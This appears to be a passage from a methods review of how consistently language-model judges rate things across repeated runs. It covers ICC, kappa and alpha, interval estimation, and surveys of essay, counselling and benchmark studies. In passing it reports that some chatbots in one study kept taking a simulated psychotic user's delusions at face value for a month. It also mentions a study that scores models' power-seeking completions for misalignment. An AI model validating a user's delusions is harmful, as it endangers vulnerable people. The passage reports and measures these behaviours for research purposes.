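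The choice of coefficient also matters in real data. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored clinical summaries in five runs. The ICC was at least 0.88 for every model and prompt, but Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of exact agreement, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. With a prompt that contained no examples, Mistral Large had an ICC of 0.92 and a kappa of 0.66. Fleiss' kappa gives no credit for near misses, which probably explains part of the gap. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers could search for the coefficient that makes their procedure look best, and they want the choice to be based on how the ratings will be used.

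### Which statistic to choose

Koo and Li recommend absolute agreement for every retest because repeated measurements mean nothing if they don't agree. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* also uses absolute agreement, because a benchmark needs different judges to give an answer the same score. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses the consistency form to compare models with human graders, and reports any shift in scores separately as bias. Both choices are defensible, as long as every consistency coefficient is reported with the size of the shift.

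Ten Hove and colleagues recommend absolute agreement for comparisons with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, and consistency for rankings. Their advice on rankings assumes that the same raters assess everyone. If different runs cover different essays, some or all of any shift in ratings between runs must count as error.

For repeated runs of an unchanged model, the choice of ICC form should make little difference, because nothing distinguishes the first run from the second and neither should be systematically higher. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* lists a single-rater study as a possible use of the one-way ICC, provided the procedure introduces no bias, and Mustahsan and colleagues use this form for repeated runs. Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating all three single-rating forms. If they are nearly equal, there is no sign of a systematic shift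 between runs, and the one-way form is adequate. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, there is a shift that makes the one-way form misleading, and the report should give the other two.

With machine ratings, such a gap may also mean that something changed between the runs, such as the model version. The investigator should look for the cause before publishing any of the coefficients.

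A sensible default for numerical ratings is to report the absolute-agreement ICC for a single run, along with the consistency ICC, exact agreement and the standard error of measurement. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports the consistency ICC to show whether judges agree on which responses are better, and the absolute-agreement ICC to show whether they use the scale in the same way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistency ICC of 0.977 for three runs of a Claude model. It also reports that 94% of scores were identical in all three runs, which most readers will find easier to picture.

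### Confidence intervals

The usual interval for a correlation between two runs comes from a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts the correlation r into a quantity z whose error is roughly bell-shaped:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3) for n items

To calculate a 95% confidence interval, the investigator converts the correlation to Fisher's z, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts the two limits back into correlations. For a correlation of 0.85, z is 1.256. With 30 items the standard error is 0.192, so the limits are 0.879 and 1.633, which correspond to correlations of 0.71 and 0.93.

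| Items | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.81 to 0.88 |

With 30 items and an estimate of 0.85, the true value could be well below the cut-off for "good" or above the one for "excellent". At the same estimate, the lower limit of the confidence interval reaches 0.80 only with about 160 items. Intervals for an ICC use a different formula but are similar when there are two runs.

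The n in this formula is the number of items, not the number of ratings. If 100 essays are each rated five times, there are still only 100 independent items, and using n = 500 would make the interval much too narrow. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found that pooling runs in this way overstated or understated the uncertainty of benchmark scores by a factor of about two.

The items may not be independent either. If 200 answers respond to only ten exam questions, one badly worded question can affect 20 of them. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* uses a cluster bootstrap to account for this. The computer draws questions at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original study, then recalculates the coefficient from all the answers to those questions. It repeats this many times, often 2,000, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

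Zhu applied this method to the model's error rate of 4.72% and got an interval of 2.6% to 6.9%. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would have given an interval less than half as wide, from 3.7% to 5.7%. The 180 answers came from only 13 questions.

### Single runs and averages

Averaging several runs makes ratings more reliable, because independent errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

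reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single run and k is the number of runs. The formula follows from the definition of reliability as a share of variance. If r is 0.60, true differences account for 60% of the variance and error for 40%. Averaging six runs leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the error variance by six, so the reliability becomes 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 / 6) = 0.90.

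To find how many runs a target requires, the investigator can turn the formula round:

k = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target))

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* solves the formula this way to find how many runs would reach 0.80. The table gives the number of runs, rounded up, for several starting points.

| Reliability of a single run | Runs for 0.80 | Runs for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6 | 14 |
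| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 3 |

The estimated number of runs is only as precise as the estimate of r. If the 0.60 comes from two runs on 30 essays, its 95% interval is 0.31 to 0.79, and the number of runs needed for 0.90 could be from 3 to 21. With 200 essays, the range is 5 to 9. More runs do not reduce the effects of prompt wording or any bias the model repeats across runs.

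Because of this formula, a coefficient for an average can be much higher than one for a single run. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, applies Koo and Li's labels to an averaged coefficient, ICC(3,k). With three runs, an averaged value of 0.75, the start of "good", corresponds to only 0.50 for a single run, and an "excellent" 0.90 corresponds to 0.75. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human annotators graded answers from 0 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, which is below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable, while the ICC for the panel's average was 0.802, which counts as good. The ICC is the relevant figure for the study, which analyses the panel averages, but not for someone planning to hire a single annotator.

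The k in the coefficient must also match the number of ratings averaged in practice. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports an ICC of 0.20 for one expert's rating of a counselling transcript and 0.79 for the average of 15 experts' ratings. But only eight to ten experts rated each transcript, so according to the paper, 0.79 does not directly describe those averages. For an average of nine experts' ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.69.

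The formula doesn't apply to a choice between two answers, where people usually take a majority vote. For each of 29 questions, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two responses was better. On average, a vote over three runs had about a 90% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50, and a vote over 11 runs had a 95% chance. On the 15 questions where the models changed their answers most, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. Running every item the same number of times therefore wastes money on the clear cases and gives too few runs for the close ones.

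### When nearly every rating is the same

A reliability coefficient can be close to zero, or even negative, when raters rarely disagree. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) is an example. The researchers sent 15 chatbots the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated each reply from 1, for a chatbot that takes the user's claims at face value, to 4, for one that consistently treats them as a clinical problem. The coefficients therefore describe agreement between people, not language models.

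Krippendorff's alpha was 0.761 across all 449 replies. Sterna and colleagues also calculated it for each chatbot separately. It was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but negative for four chatbots that stayed at stage 1 for the whole month, even though the students agreed most on these four. These chatbots' replies had almost no true variance, so the few disagreements made up nearly all the variance in the ratings.

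The same arithmetic applies to a model's repeated runs. Suppose a model rates 100 essays twice and gives every essay a 3, except for a single 4 in each run. If the two 4s go to different essays, exact agreement is 98%, but the Pearson correlation, the ICC and alpha are all about zero. If both 4s go to the same essay, all three coefficients are 1.00. If the model gives every essay a 3 in both runs, the coefficients are undefined because calculating them would require dividing zero by zero.

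Researchers sometimes treat a negative ICC as evidence of inconsistency even when the scores barely vary. *Same child, different risk* calculates an ICC for each of seven models from its scores in six domains over three runs, and describes DeepSeek's value of −0.400 as "Poor (negative)". A note in the paper attributes this value to nearly uniform scores across the domains, which make the estimate unstable. Six domains would be too few for a precise estimate even if the scores had varied more.

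A milder version of the problem is more common. Yagubyan's two models also scored each response 50 times on a ten-point scale, and the ICCs were 0.58 and 0.77. The responses were all good, averaging about 9.3, so they differed little. The typical error in a single score was 0.6 points. If the true scores had varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same error would have given a reliability of about 0.86.

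Yes-or-no labels cause a similar problem when one answer is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators said yes to one question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.846 for the same answers. The two differ because kappa puts chance agreement at 79%, the rate expected if two people each said yes at random 11.8% of the time, while AC1 puts it at 21%. Both results imply that the annotators agreed about 88% of the time.

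*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, notes that AC1 tends to be more stable when one category dominates, but that doesn't make kappa wrong here. By the same arithmetic, when one annotator said yes, another said yes only about 48% of the time. That number matters to anyone who needs to find the rare cases, and the high AC1 doesn't show it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports exact agreement next to alpha and kappa, so that readers can tell whether a low alpha or kappa comes from inconsistent judges or from lopsided labels.

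High exact agreement is not enough either, since a model that gives every essay a 3 will have perfect agreement between runs. An investigator who gets a low coefficient and high agreement should count how often the model used each rating and then read some of the essays. If the essays are alike, the investigator can learn little about the model from the coefficient. A more varied set would be a better test, provided the model will be used on essays that vary that much. If the essays clearly differ and the model gives them all a 3, the low coefficient is correct, because the ratings can't separate good essays from bad ones. Extra runs will not help much, but a finer scale or more specific marking criteria might.

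## What studies of repeated model ratings have found

Published coefficients for repeated machine ratings range from about 0 to 1. They depend on the model, the task, how much the rated items differ, the temperature, and whether the researchers used a developer interface or a chat window. Many of the labels researchers gave their coefficients only partly fit their study designs.

### An early study of small models

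In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) made an early attempt to apply psychometric labels to model judges. They took 55 questions from three benchmarks (standard question sets for testing language models) and collected five answers to each. Three small open models then chose the best answer, 100 times per question at each of five temperatures. The researchers summarised the choices with McDonald's omega, a relative of Cronbach's alpha, treating each repeat as if it were one question on a test.

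Above temperature zero, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, and only one of the 36 values reached 0.80. At temperature zero it was exactly 1 every time. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used a common set of labels (0.7 acceptable, 0.8 good, 0.9 excellent) and called the reliability of two of the three models questionable.

The study's design gives these labels little support. Omega requires numerical scores, but the models chose among options lettered A to E in random order, so any numbers assigned to the letters are arbitrary. The formula in the paper gives the reliability of the sum of all 100 repeats. If that is 0.70, the reliability of a single choice is about 0.02 by the Spearman-Brown formula, which would mean that the models chose almost at random even at low temperatures. For Llama 3, omega on reading-comprehension questions fell from 0.63 at temperature 1 to 0.53 at 0.25, although less random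 sampling should make choices more repeatable. The software may have calculated a different version of omega from the one in the formula.

The paper's argument about temperature zero has held up better. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty called the identical outputs at that setting "fixed randomness", because repeating one output exactly doesn't make it representative of the judgements the model could have given.

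### The task and the marking scheme

The same model can be much more consistent on one task than on another. *Rating Roulette* had three open models rate every item three times with unchanged prompts and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article, and another was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

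| Model | Factual consistency of summaries | Better of two conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of conversation pairs. People seem to find this task hard too, since the alpha between human judges was 0.48. In a third task, the models scored summaries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy, but all three models were inconsistent about fluency.

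The researchers compared these values with 0.8, which they describe as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. The cut-off suits their design, because alpha describes a single run and many users collect only one. People usually apply 0.8 to agreement between different coders. Repeated ratings from the same coder should agree more closely, so 0.8 is a fairly lenient threshold for a model's agreement across its own runs.

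Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, found that repeatability differed greatly between tasks, even on the same material. They split the recordings and transcripts of 15 call-centre conversations into 552 segments. Three models rated each segment four times, at a temperature of 0.3, on 213 measures such as the caller's emotions, engagement and intentions. Simple counts and lengths were highly repeatable, but measures that needed interpretation often were not. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single run was 0.90 for measures of intention and 0.50 for measures of emotional tone.

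Krzemińska and colleagues graded the coefficients with boundaries at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the same as Koo and Li's. They sensibly used single-run coefficients for systems that must react during a call and averaged ones for later analysis. But the 552 segments come from only 15 calls, so a coefficient just above 0.9 could easily fall below that boundary with other callers. They left out measures on which at least 99% of the ratings were the same. A measure with 97% identical ratings would have stayed in, and it could get a low ICC even if the model's ratings rarely changed between runs.

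Models can also change the marking scheme between runs. Rony, Tan and Arsovski (2025), in *Educational justice*, had six models mark 26 essays by business students five times each. The ICC was about 0.78 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-4o, and around 0.5 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was below 0.5 for Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Gemini's absolute-agreement ICC was below 0.1.

The models' written comments suggest one reason for the low values. GPT-4o marked "Referencing and Citation" out of 10 in one run and "Use of Sources and Referencing" out of 15 in another. The prompt included the marking criteria, but some models used criteria that weren't in it or left some out. Some also added up the marks wrongly. Users could avoid much of this by asking for one number per criterion, stating each maximum and adding up the marks with ordinary software.

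Rony and colleagues used Koo and Li's bands, which rate GPT-4o mini's ICC of 0.78 as good. But Koo and Li suggest using at least 30 subjects and apply the bands to the confidence interval. With 26 essays, the 95% interval is about 0.66 to 0.88, so "moderate to good" would be the right label, and GPT-4o mini's lead over GPT-4o is too small to be meaningful. Rony and colleagues also report a repeatability coefficient, the limit within which two marks for the same essay should differ in 95% of cases. It was 8.5 marks for GPT-4o mini and 12.6 for GPT-4. A teacher can use this measure more directly than the ICC.

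Other essay studies have found higher values. For *iRULER* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 640 essays by English learners five times at temperature zero, and Krippendorff's alpha for language use was 0.92 (95% interval 0.90 to 0.94). In a preregistered audit of 2,377 essays, Sunkavalli (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026) needed at most two runs to reach a reliability of 0.80. These studies used different models, essays and instructions from those of Rony and colleagues, so it isn't possible to tell which difference matters most.

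### How much the items differ

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found lower reliability for reading-comprehension questions than for difficult reasoning questions. They suggest that the models had trouble choosing among the reading answers because nearly all of them were correct. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because at least half of the reasoning questions had no correct answer among the five, so those choices may not have been easy either.

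Yagubyan chose pairs of responses that were close in quality. On average, 13.6% of a judge's 50 verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict, but the rate varied widely across the 29 questions. One judge gave the same verdict every time on eight questions and the other did so on ten, while each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The order of the two responses also varied at random, so some of the changes in verdict may reflect a preference for whichever response came first.

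Yagubyan classes an ICC below 0.60 as poor to moderate but calls the design a stress test, so a low ICC on these pairs shouldn't be generalized to responses that differ more.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, uses GPT-4o mini as its judge. The researchers ran the judge ten times on 200 examples per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. That is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so the researchers recommend reading the ranking as a few broad tiers.

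*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested the reliability of its judge on a sample with a wide spread of scores. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how models completed sentences such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", from 0 for a badly misaligned answer to 10 for a fully aligned one. For the test, the researchers picked 100 completions, about a third each from the low, middle and high parts of the scale. Across three runs at temperature zero, the ICC was 0.977.

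The mix of completions probably raised the ICC of 0.977, but the researchers' description of the judge's repeatability as near-perfect is still fair for any reasonably varied set. Error made up 2.3% of the variance. If another set of completions had the same error but half the standard deviation, the ICC would be about 0.91. With a third of the standard deviation, it would be 0.79.

### Temperature

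In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score answers from a company's internal chatbot. Each model rated the answers from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Completeness scores were the least stable. Lowering the temperature almost eliminated the variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and clearly reduced it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It made little difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature 0.

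Lau reports standard deviations and applies no cut-off. This suits a company that wants to know whether the same answer might pass one quality check and fail the next, but standard deviations don't show whether the scores separate good answers from bad ones. Averages can also hide the worst cases. At temperature 1, Gemini scored most answers consistently for accuracy but switched between 0 and 1 from run to run on a few. Some replies also had the wrong format, which led to miscalculated scores, so part of the variation may come from the software that read the replies.

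Lau concludes that all five models were substantially inconsistent even at temperature 0. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave 94% of the completions the same score in all three runs at that temperature. These findings can both be right because Lau's prompt asked for written reasoning before every score, which gives the text more chances to diverge, and completeness is a vague criterion. Lau's ten runs would also reveal more variation than three. If every score had a 2% chance of differing from the item's usual one, about 94% of items would get the usual score in all three runs, but only 82% would get it in all ten.

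A moderate temperature does not necessarily change a model's ratings much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* ran the judge once more at a temperature of 0.3, and its scores differed from those at temperature zero by an average of only 0.21 points out of 10.

*Rating Roulette* warns against switching off random sampling. On the summary task, doing so made each model's output repeatable but slightly lowered its agreement with human labels.

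| Model | Average of single runs | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The percentages are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to the consistent and inconsistent summaries. The researchers describe a trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but the drops in the last column are no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs. The gain from a majority vote is larger and is a better reason for repeated sampling.

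### Developer interface or chat window

In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) examined whether models could replace the volunteers who rate material for language experiments. They had three OpenAI models rate 687 English and Italian metaphors, such as "Lawyers are sharks", for familiarity, comprehensibility and how easily they evoke a mental image. They used all three models through the developer interface and one of them, GPT-4o mini, through the ChatGPT website as well. Each model rated the metaphors in two separate sessions in June 2025.

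The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two sessions, which compares the order of the items, for GPT-4o mini.

| Rating | Language | Developer interface | Chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | English | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Familiarity | Italian | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Mental imagery | English | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Mental imagery | Italian | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensibility | English | 0.99 | 0.91 |

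The other two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had correlations from 0.97 to 0.99 when used through the developer interface. Mangiaterra and colleagues had expected poor reliability. They attribute the difference between the interfaces to settings such as temperature, which they set to zero in the developer interface but could not control on the website.

They also calculated the ratings differently, and this may matter just as much. Through the developer interface they could see the model's probabilities for its three likeliest ratings, and they used these to compute a weighted average. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a probability of 0.768 to a rating of 2, 0.195 to a 3 and 0.037 to a 1:

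2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158

This is the average that many separate ratings would approach if the model drew them with those probabilities. Single ratings drawn this way would be whole numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.46, and about 23% of them would differ from 2. The developer-interface figures are therefore closer to the reliability of an average over many runs, while the chat figures describe single ratings.

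Mangiaterra and colleagues cite no cut-off, but they describe correlations above 0.90 as very high and reliability through the developer interface as excellent. Their design supports that description for the order of the weighted ratings within a single month. It doesn't show that one whole-number rating from the same model would be equally repeatable, and a Spearman correlation would not detect a uniform shift in the ratings. Some of the sets were also small. The chat correlation of 0.66 comes from 50 metaphors, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.47 to 0.79.

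Isolating the effect of the interface would require collecting single whole-number ratings through both interfaces. The interface comparison described earlier was similar but used benchmark answers instead of ratings. It found a large gap for a GPT-5.4 model but almost none for Claude Haiku. A researcher who plans to use a chat window therefore needs a repeat study in that window.

### The choice of model

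Krzemińska and colleagues found that reliability can depend strongly on the model. The table shows how many of their 213 measures fell into each band.

| Model | Excellent | Good | Moderate | Poor | Excellent when averaged over four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 | 43 | 48 | 76 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 126 | 22 | 15 | 50 | 156 |
| GPT-4o audio | 88 | 63 | 26 | 36 | 159 |

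Only 31 measures had excellent reliability in all three models on a single run. The newer Gemini model was more reliable overall, but its average ICC rose only for some types of measure. It went from 0.67 to 0.99 for measures of engagement and fell from 0.98 to 0.85 for measures used to personalise replies. An upgrade can therefore make some ratings less reliable even if it makes most others more consistent.

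Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ICC of 1 on all 15 measures of whether replies made sense in context, which is surprising for judgements made at a temperature of 0.3. Response caching would produce the same result. Krzemińska and colleagues had switched caching off in their own software, so it is only a possible explanation, but it is worth checking for when a study gets such figures.

*Rating Roulette* reports that newer and larger models were more consistent. But size can't explain its results, because the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, has fewer than half as many parameters as the least consistent, Llama 3.1 70B. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how consistent those models are.

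Two models can both have high repeatability and still give different ratings. Of the 31 measures with excellent repeatability in all three models tested by Krzemińska and colleagues, only nine had near-ideal agreement between every pair of models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the same 100 completions as Claude Haiku 4.5. Krippendorff's alpha between them was 0.627, and their scores differed by an average of 2.27 points out of 10. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 in 81% of cases, compared with 39% for Claude.

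The researchers note that the alpha of 0.627 is just below the conventional cut-off of 0.667, and offer Claude's ICC of 0.977 as reassurance. The high ICC doesn't make up for the low alpha, because a judge can apply its own reading of the scale perfectly consistently while another judge reads the scale differently. They also say the judges ranked the completions similarly, but a Spearman correlation of 0.60 is only modest support for that.

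### The studies side by side

The coefficients in this table are for single runs unless otherwise noted. They are not directly comparable because the studies used different statistics and items.

| Study | Design | Result | Cut-off applied | Whether the design supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and Wood-Doughty | 3 small open models, 55 questions, 100 runs, 5 temperatures | Omega for 100 repeats: 0.42 to 0.80 above temperature zero, 1 at zero | 0.7 acceptable, 0.8 good, 0.9 excellent | No; the options have no numerical order and the formula describes all the repeats together |
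| Rony and colleagues | 6 models, 26 essays, 5 runs | ICC from below 0.1 to 0.79 | Koo and Li's bands | Partly; there are too few essays for a single label |
| *Rating Roulette* | 3 open models, 3 runs | Alpha of 0.33 to 0.79 for summaries and 0.27 to 0.56 for conversations | 0.8 | Yes, for users who collect one run |
| Mangiaterra and colleagues | 3 OpenAI models, 687 metaphors, 2 sessions | Spearman correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 through the developer interface (weighted ratings) and 0.66 to 0.91 through chat | None cited; above 0.90 called very high | Yes for the order of weighted ratings, not for single whole-number ones |
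| Lau | 5 models, company chatbot answers, 10 runs, 2 temperatures | Standard deviations only; completeness least stable | None | No cut-off to support |
| Krzemińska and colleagues | 3 models, 552 call segments, 4 runs, temperature 0.3 | 31 of 213 measures excellent in all three models | 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 | Mostly, though the segments come from only 15 calls |
| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 completions, 3 runs, temperature zero | ICC of 0.977; alpha of 0.627 with a second judge | 0.667 for agreement between judges | Yes, and the agreement falls short of it |
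| Yagubyan | 2 OpenAI models, 29 pairs of responses, 50 runs | On average, 13.6% of verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one | ICC below 0.60 called poor to moderate | Only for responses of similar quality |

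## Whether stable ratings are also accurate

A model can pass any reliability cut-off and still be wrong, because a mistake that it makes in every run adds nothing to the variance between runs. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, but a model's ratings of it average 4.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.3. The error has two parts:

average squared error = repeated error² + run-to-run variance

If a model's ratings have a bias of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, the mean squared error is 1.5² + 0.3² = 2.34, so a single rating is typically off by about 1.53 points. Averaging ten runs only reduces this to 1.50, because averaging doesn't remove the bias. A repeat study measures only the variation between runs, which adds little to the error in this case.

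In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes asked language models to choose the better of two chatbot answers. They repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature zero, and also swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time, ignoring ties. An unbiased judge would be close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time. The other 19 models in the study had less position bias than these two.

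Models also repeat factual mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in 15 random samples and at temperature zero. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors.

Written reasoning may make mistakes more repeatable too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, but running them again was less likely to expose the remaining mistakes.

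### Four models and 15 counselling experts

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (August 2026 version) measures repeatability and closeness to expert judgement on the same material. The material was 18 counselling sessions in Japanese, in which one language model played the counsellor and another played a client with a problem at work. Six sessions used GPT-4 Turbo with a one-line instruction to be supportive. Six used the same model with a structured method that required the counsellor to reflect the client's words back twice before each question. The last six used Claude 3 Opus with the structured method.

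GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each rated every transcript three times on five scales from 1 to 5. Fifteen counselling experts, 11 of whom had at least ten years' experience, rated the transcripts without knowing which counsellor was which. Eight to ten of them rated each transcript.

The scales draw on motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. "Change talk" is what a client says in favour of changing, and "sustain talk" is what the client says against it.

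| Scale | Single-run ICC, range for the four models | ICC for one expert | Average model score minus average expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.20 | −0.1 to +0.8 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.33 to 0.66 | 0.03 | +0.9 to +1.5 |
| Partnership | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.0 to +0.8 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.20 | +0.4 to +1.0 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 to 0.82 | 0.25 | +1.2 to +1.9 |

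All four models rated overall quality more than a point higher than the experts did. Models with almost the same reliability could differ greatly in how close their ratings were to the experts' ratings. On cultivating change talk, Fable 5 had an ICC of 0.96 and scored 0.1 points above the experts, while Gemini had an ICC of 0.94 and scored 0.8 points above them.

Some models score too generously and also rank the counsellors in a different order from the experts, so subtracting a constant from their scores would not be enough to correct them. The experts gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.39 for overall quality with the one-line instruction and 3.22 with the structured method. GPT-5.5 gave it 4.61 and 4.14, and Fable 5 gave it 4.44 and 3.97, so both rated the one-line version higher. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two versions about equally, and only Gemini clearly rated the structured version higher,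 as the experts did.

The written comments suggest a reason. Experts complained that the counsellors were too directive and reflected clients' feelings only superficially, while the models often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan.

### What the experts' disagreement means

Single experts agreed with one another at only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the scales. These figures don't show whether requiring 0.90 from a model is unfair, or whether reaching it is impressive, because the models' figures measure each model's agreement with itself. A fair comparison would need experts to rate the same transcripts twice, which the study did not include.

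Requiring a reliability of 0.90 between runs can still be reasonable if a decision depends on one score. But reaching it does not mean that a model meets a professional standard, and professionals may not share a standard for these scales that is precise enough for anyone to meet.

The disagreement also limits the experts' usefulness as a standard. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of nine experts' ratings has a reliability of about 0.75 for overall quality, which is enough to roughly order the transcripts. For softening sustain talk, the reliability is only about 0.22, so a model that ordered the transcripts differently on that scale would not necessarily be wrong. The experts had little to judge on that scale because the simulated clients put up little resistance.

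The experts' average scores are much more certain than their rankings. The gaps in overall quality have standard errors of about 0.13 points, so chance disagreement among experts can't explain a gap of 1.2 points or more. The experts did not train together on how to use the scales, whereas raters in some earlier studies trained together for about 40 hours. A trained panel might have given higher scores. The researchers therefore treat the panel as a professional comparison, not an error-free standard.

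*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Three model judges rated how comprehensive some legal reasoning was, and they agreed with one another more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41) than three human annotators did (0.09). Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own instead of following human judgement. That may be true, but when three annotators agree this little, their average is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge's scores could not correlate strongly with it.

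### Model judges and clinicians

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* compares four model judges with three experts who have psychiatric training. Both groups rated replies to 1,000 messages from counselling conversations, scoring seven qualities from 1 to 5. Nine language models wrote most of the replies. The researchers averaged each replying model's scores over all the conversations before calculating any coefficients. Averaging removes nearly all the random error in single ratings, so more runs would not fix the remaining disagreements.

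| Quality | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Judge's average minus experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.2 to +0.8 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.1 to +0.5 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.6 to +0.8 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.4 to +0.7 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | 0.0 to +0.4 |
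| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.1 to +0.3 |

The judges ranked the models for empathy much as the experts did, but the judges' scores were too high. GPT-4o's empathy ratings averaged 4.78, compared with 3.96 from the experts. A company could perhaps use such a judge to choose the most empathetic of several chatbots, but not to check that a chatbot scores at least 4.5. Even the ranking is uncertain, because each coefficient is calculated from only nine averages. For GPT-4o's empathy ratings, the 95% interval for the consistency ICC runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

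The researchers conclude that nobody can yet reliably automate safety ratings. The low coefficients for safety may partly reflect a lack of variation, since the experts' averages for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. Still, the study gives no good reason to trust these judges on safety. Averages over 1,000 replies also can't show whether a judge would notice a single dangerous one.

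### Self-descriptions and behaviour

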